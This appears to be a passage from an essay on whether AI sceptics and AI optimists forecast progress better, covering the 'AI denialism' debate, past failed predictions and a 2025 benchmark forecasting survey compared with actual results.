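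People don't apply this kind of argument evenly. In one of five experiments in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, by Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, participants were more sceptical of scientific explanations that attributed their own beliefs to abnormal mental functioning than of explanations that did the same for beliefs they opposed. This is a good reason to be careful with an explanation of AI scepticism that seems obviously right to people who expect rapid progress.

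### The charge of "AI denialism"

The best-known explanation of this kind comes from Louis Rosenberg, a longtime AI researcher who runs Unanimous AI. About three years after ChatGPT launched, he wrote in VentureBeat that the public had fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". He compared this denial to the first stage of grief, arguing that people face the prospect of losing their "cognitive supremacy".

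But people would dislike that prospect whether it was two years away or two hundred, so their distress doesn't show how close it is. Rosenberg needs separate evidence that the doubters are wrong, and he offers some. He writes that AI is far more capable than most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier, and he mentions the improvement in Gemini 3. This is decent evidence against anyone who thought AI had stopped improving. He also cites a Deloitte survey in which 91% of organisations planned to raise their AI investment in 2026, but that shows only what organisations expected.

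Rosenberg attributes the doubts to "pundits and influencers" and names none of them. He made much the same argument on the website Big Think in *The Rise of AI Denialism*, and the lawyer Richard Stevens replied on Mind Matters with *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. Stevens complains that Rosenberg cites no one who holds the views he attacks. He also accuses Rosenberg of confusing denialism, which means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, with denial, which is a way of coping with something unpleasant. He writes that calling critics denialists prejudices readers against them before anyone has considered their arguments.

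Stevens gives the claim that "AI systems never improve" as one example of what would count as denialism. That seems right if the claim is about the past. Someone who has seen the test results since 2022 and still insists that AI hasn't improved is rejecting an established fact. But someone who says that AI won't be any better in 2028 is making a forecast, and there is no fact about 2028 yet for them to deny.

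It can be fair to call a forecast "denial" when a well-tested theory makes it almost certain to be wrong, as with a forecast that next year's solar eclipse won't happen. No theory of AI progress offers nearly that much certainty. Several different curves fit METR's time horizons about equally well, including one that levels off. A forecast that AI will stop improving may still be a bad one, but its critics have to show why.

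The linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, objects to the label for a different reason. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), she writes that she and other opponents of AI reject the industry's project and want to draw attention to the harm it does, and that they are neither afraid nor badly informed. Their position doesn't depend on predictions about what AI will be able to do. She also points out that Rosenberg is the chief executive of an AI company. That is a reason to give his word less weight, but it doesn't refute him, just as Mind Matters' commitment to "human exceptionalism" doesn't refute Stevens.

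Mounk is more specific than Rosenberg. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he describes three kinds of denialism in the press. Some articles dismiss AI as incompetent. Some call it a stochastic parrot, which only strings together words that tend to go together. Others argue that commentators have greatly exaggerated its effect on the economy. Mounk also criticizes by name the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT.

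None of these is the strict ceiling claim. The first is about what AI can do now, the second is about how it works, and the third is about its effect on the economy. A person could believe all three and still expect better systems next year. The first comes closest to denying a fact, since anyone can check it by trying a chatbot. The third hardly counts as denial, because Mounk concedes that the promised productivity gains haven't arrived. He predicts that they will, so he and the economists he criticises disagree about the future.

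Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of something closer to the strict claim. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he writes that "at each GPT level" since 2019, Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. If that is accurate, Pinker has repeatedly made the same mistake, but this is an opponent's summary. In the argument Alexander quotes, Pinker says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. That rules out an all-knowing machine but leaves today's machines a lot of room to improve.

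### Why people might predict too much progress

People who expect rapid gains have motives too. For AI companies, these include money and, less obviously, the wish to be doing something important. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the technology industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people cannot understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. On this account, even a warning that AI could kill everyone flatters the people building it, because it implies that they are geniuses.

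The wish for importance explains some cases better than a financial motive does. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted the article, gave up his job at Anthropic to warn that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. But the same wish would have explained his staying to help build the technology, so his resignation is little evidence that it motivated him.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks at the audience for such warnings. It lists earlier fears that technology would destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, pollution or overpopulation, and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply. The list is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one of these predictions had come true, nobody would be alive to write the essay. Palladium also concedes that the reasoning behind each prediction needs to be evaluated separately.

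A record of past forecasts is better evidence than a motive, because it shows how often a way of forecasting is right. The optimists' record is poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, but ten years later hospitals still train them.

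Speech recognition has a longer list of failed predictions. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls with some embarrassment that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. By 2005, Bill Gates had at various times predicted that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015.

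In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes a similar complaint about people who warn that AGI is imminent. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says their predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception", and he adds that the hype has made AI companies very rich.

These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates for human-level AI, but they don't support a ceiling. Speech recognition eventually met the old expectations, though by Pieraccini's account it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. He calls large language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, and expects other kinds of model to replace them and fix many of their problems.

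### Which way have forecasters been wrong?

Anyone can pick famous failed forecasts from either side, so a survey that collects forecasts in advance is a fairer test. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict results for the end of that year, and Epoch AI later reviewed their 421 responses. The table compares the median forecast with what happened. It also gives the error for a forecast of no improvement, which nobody in the survey was asked to make. The figures are percentages and the errors are percentage points, except for RE-Bench, where human experts set the score of 1.

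| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error of the median | Error of "no improvement" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 48.1 |
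| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 16.7 |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast of no improvement was less accurate on all five, even SWE-bench Verified. The figures aren't perfectly comparable because OSWorld's tasks changed during the year and OpenAI itself measured the starting score on FrontierMath, but these problems are too small to reverse the result.

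Faulty problems may explain part of the miss on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and it didn't check them all. If models had failed all the problems it found to be flawed and solved the rest, they would have scored about 84%, close to the actual 80.9%. Before that audit, Epoch AI's reviewer had doubted this explanation, putting the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%. The flaws also didn't make all of these problems unsolvable, because 87% of the benchmark's problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs.

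These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They did overestimate how much the public would worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

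In this survey, people who think human-level AI is near and people who think it is far off were about equally good at forecasting the benchmarks. Those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

A single release can distort forecasts in either direction. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected the best FrontierMath score to pass 50% in 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable. He attributes his overestimate partly to reading too much into o3's sudden jump. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was far too low before OpenAI announced o3 and somewhat too high afterwards.

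Experts have erred in both directions over longer periods. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked two surveys in which Katja Grace asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Of the milestones he could grade from the 2016 survey, researchers had predicted six too early and six too late. Nine milestones came sooner than researchers predicted in the 2022 survey, and none came later.

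Part of that second result is an effect of timing, so it is weaker evidence that researchers are too cautious than it looks. Alexander was writing about a year after the survey, and the earliest date researchers had given for any milestone was 2024, so a milestone could already have arrived early but none could yet be late. A fairer test uses the dates by which researchers gave each milestone a 10% chance. If those dates were accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive before them, and eight already had. Some of these, such as beating professional poker players, had happened before the survey, so part of the error came from researchers not knowing what AI had already done.

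Alexander suggests that many experts choose a date that sounds far enough away. He cites Platt's Law, the joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years off. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' dates for the milestones moved later by a median of three years. If they had given the same number of years each time, the dates would have moved by six. Choosing dates that way makes forecasts too early while progress is slow and too late once it speeds up.

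Recent evidence mostly suggests that forecasters and experts underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with dangerous biological work.

Simon and Minsky made forecasts about all human work, decades ahead, while the recent surveys mostly concern particular tests and tasks a year or a few years ahead. Forecasters have often been too optimistic about the broad, long-range questions and, lately, too pessimistic about the narrow, short-range ones. Simon's failed forecast is therefore weak evidence that next year's model will be no better than this year's. Cybench scores are also weak evidence that machines will do every job by 2030.
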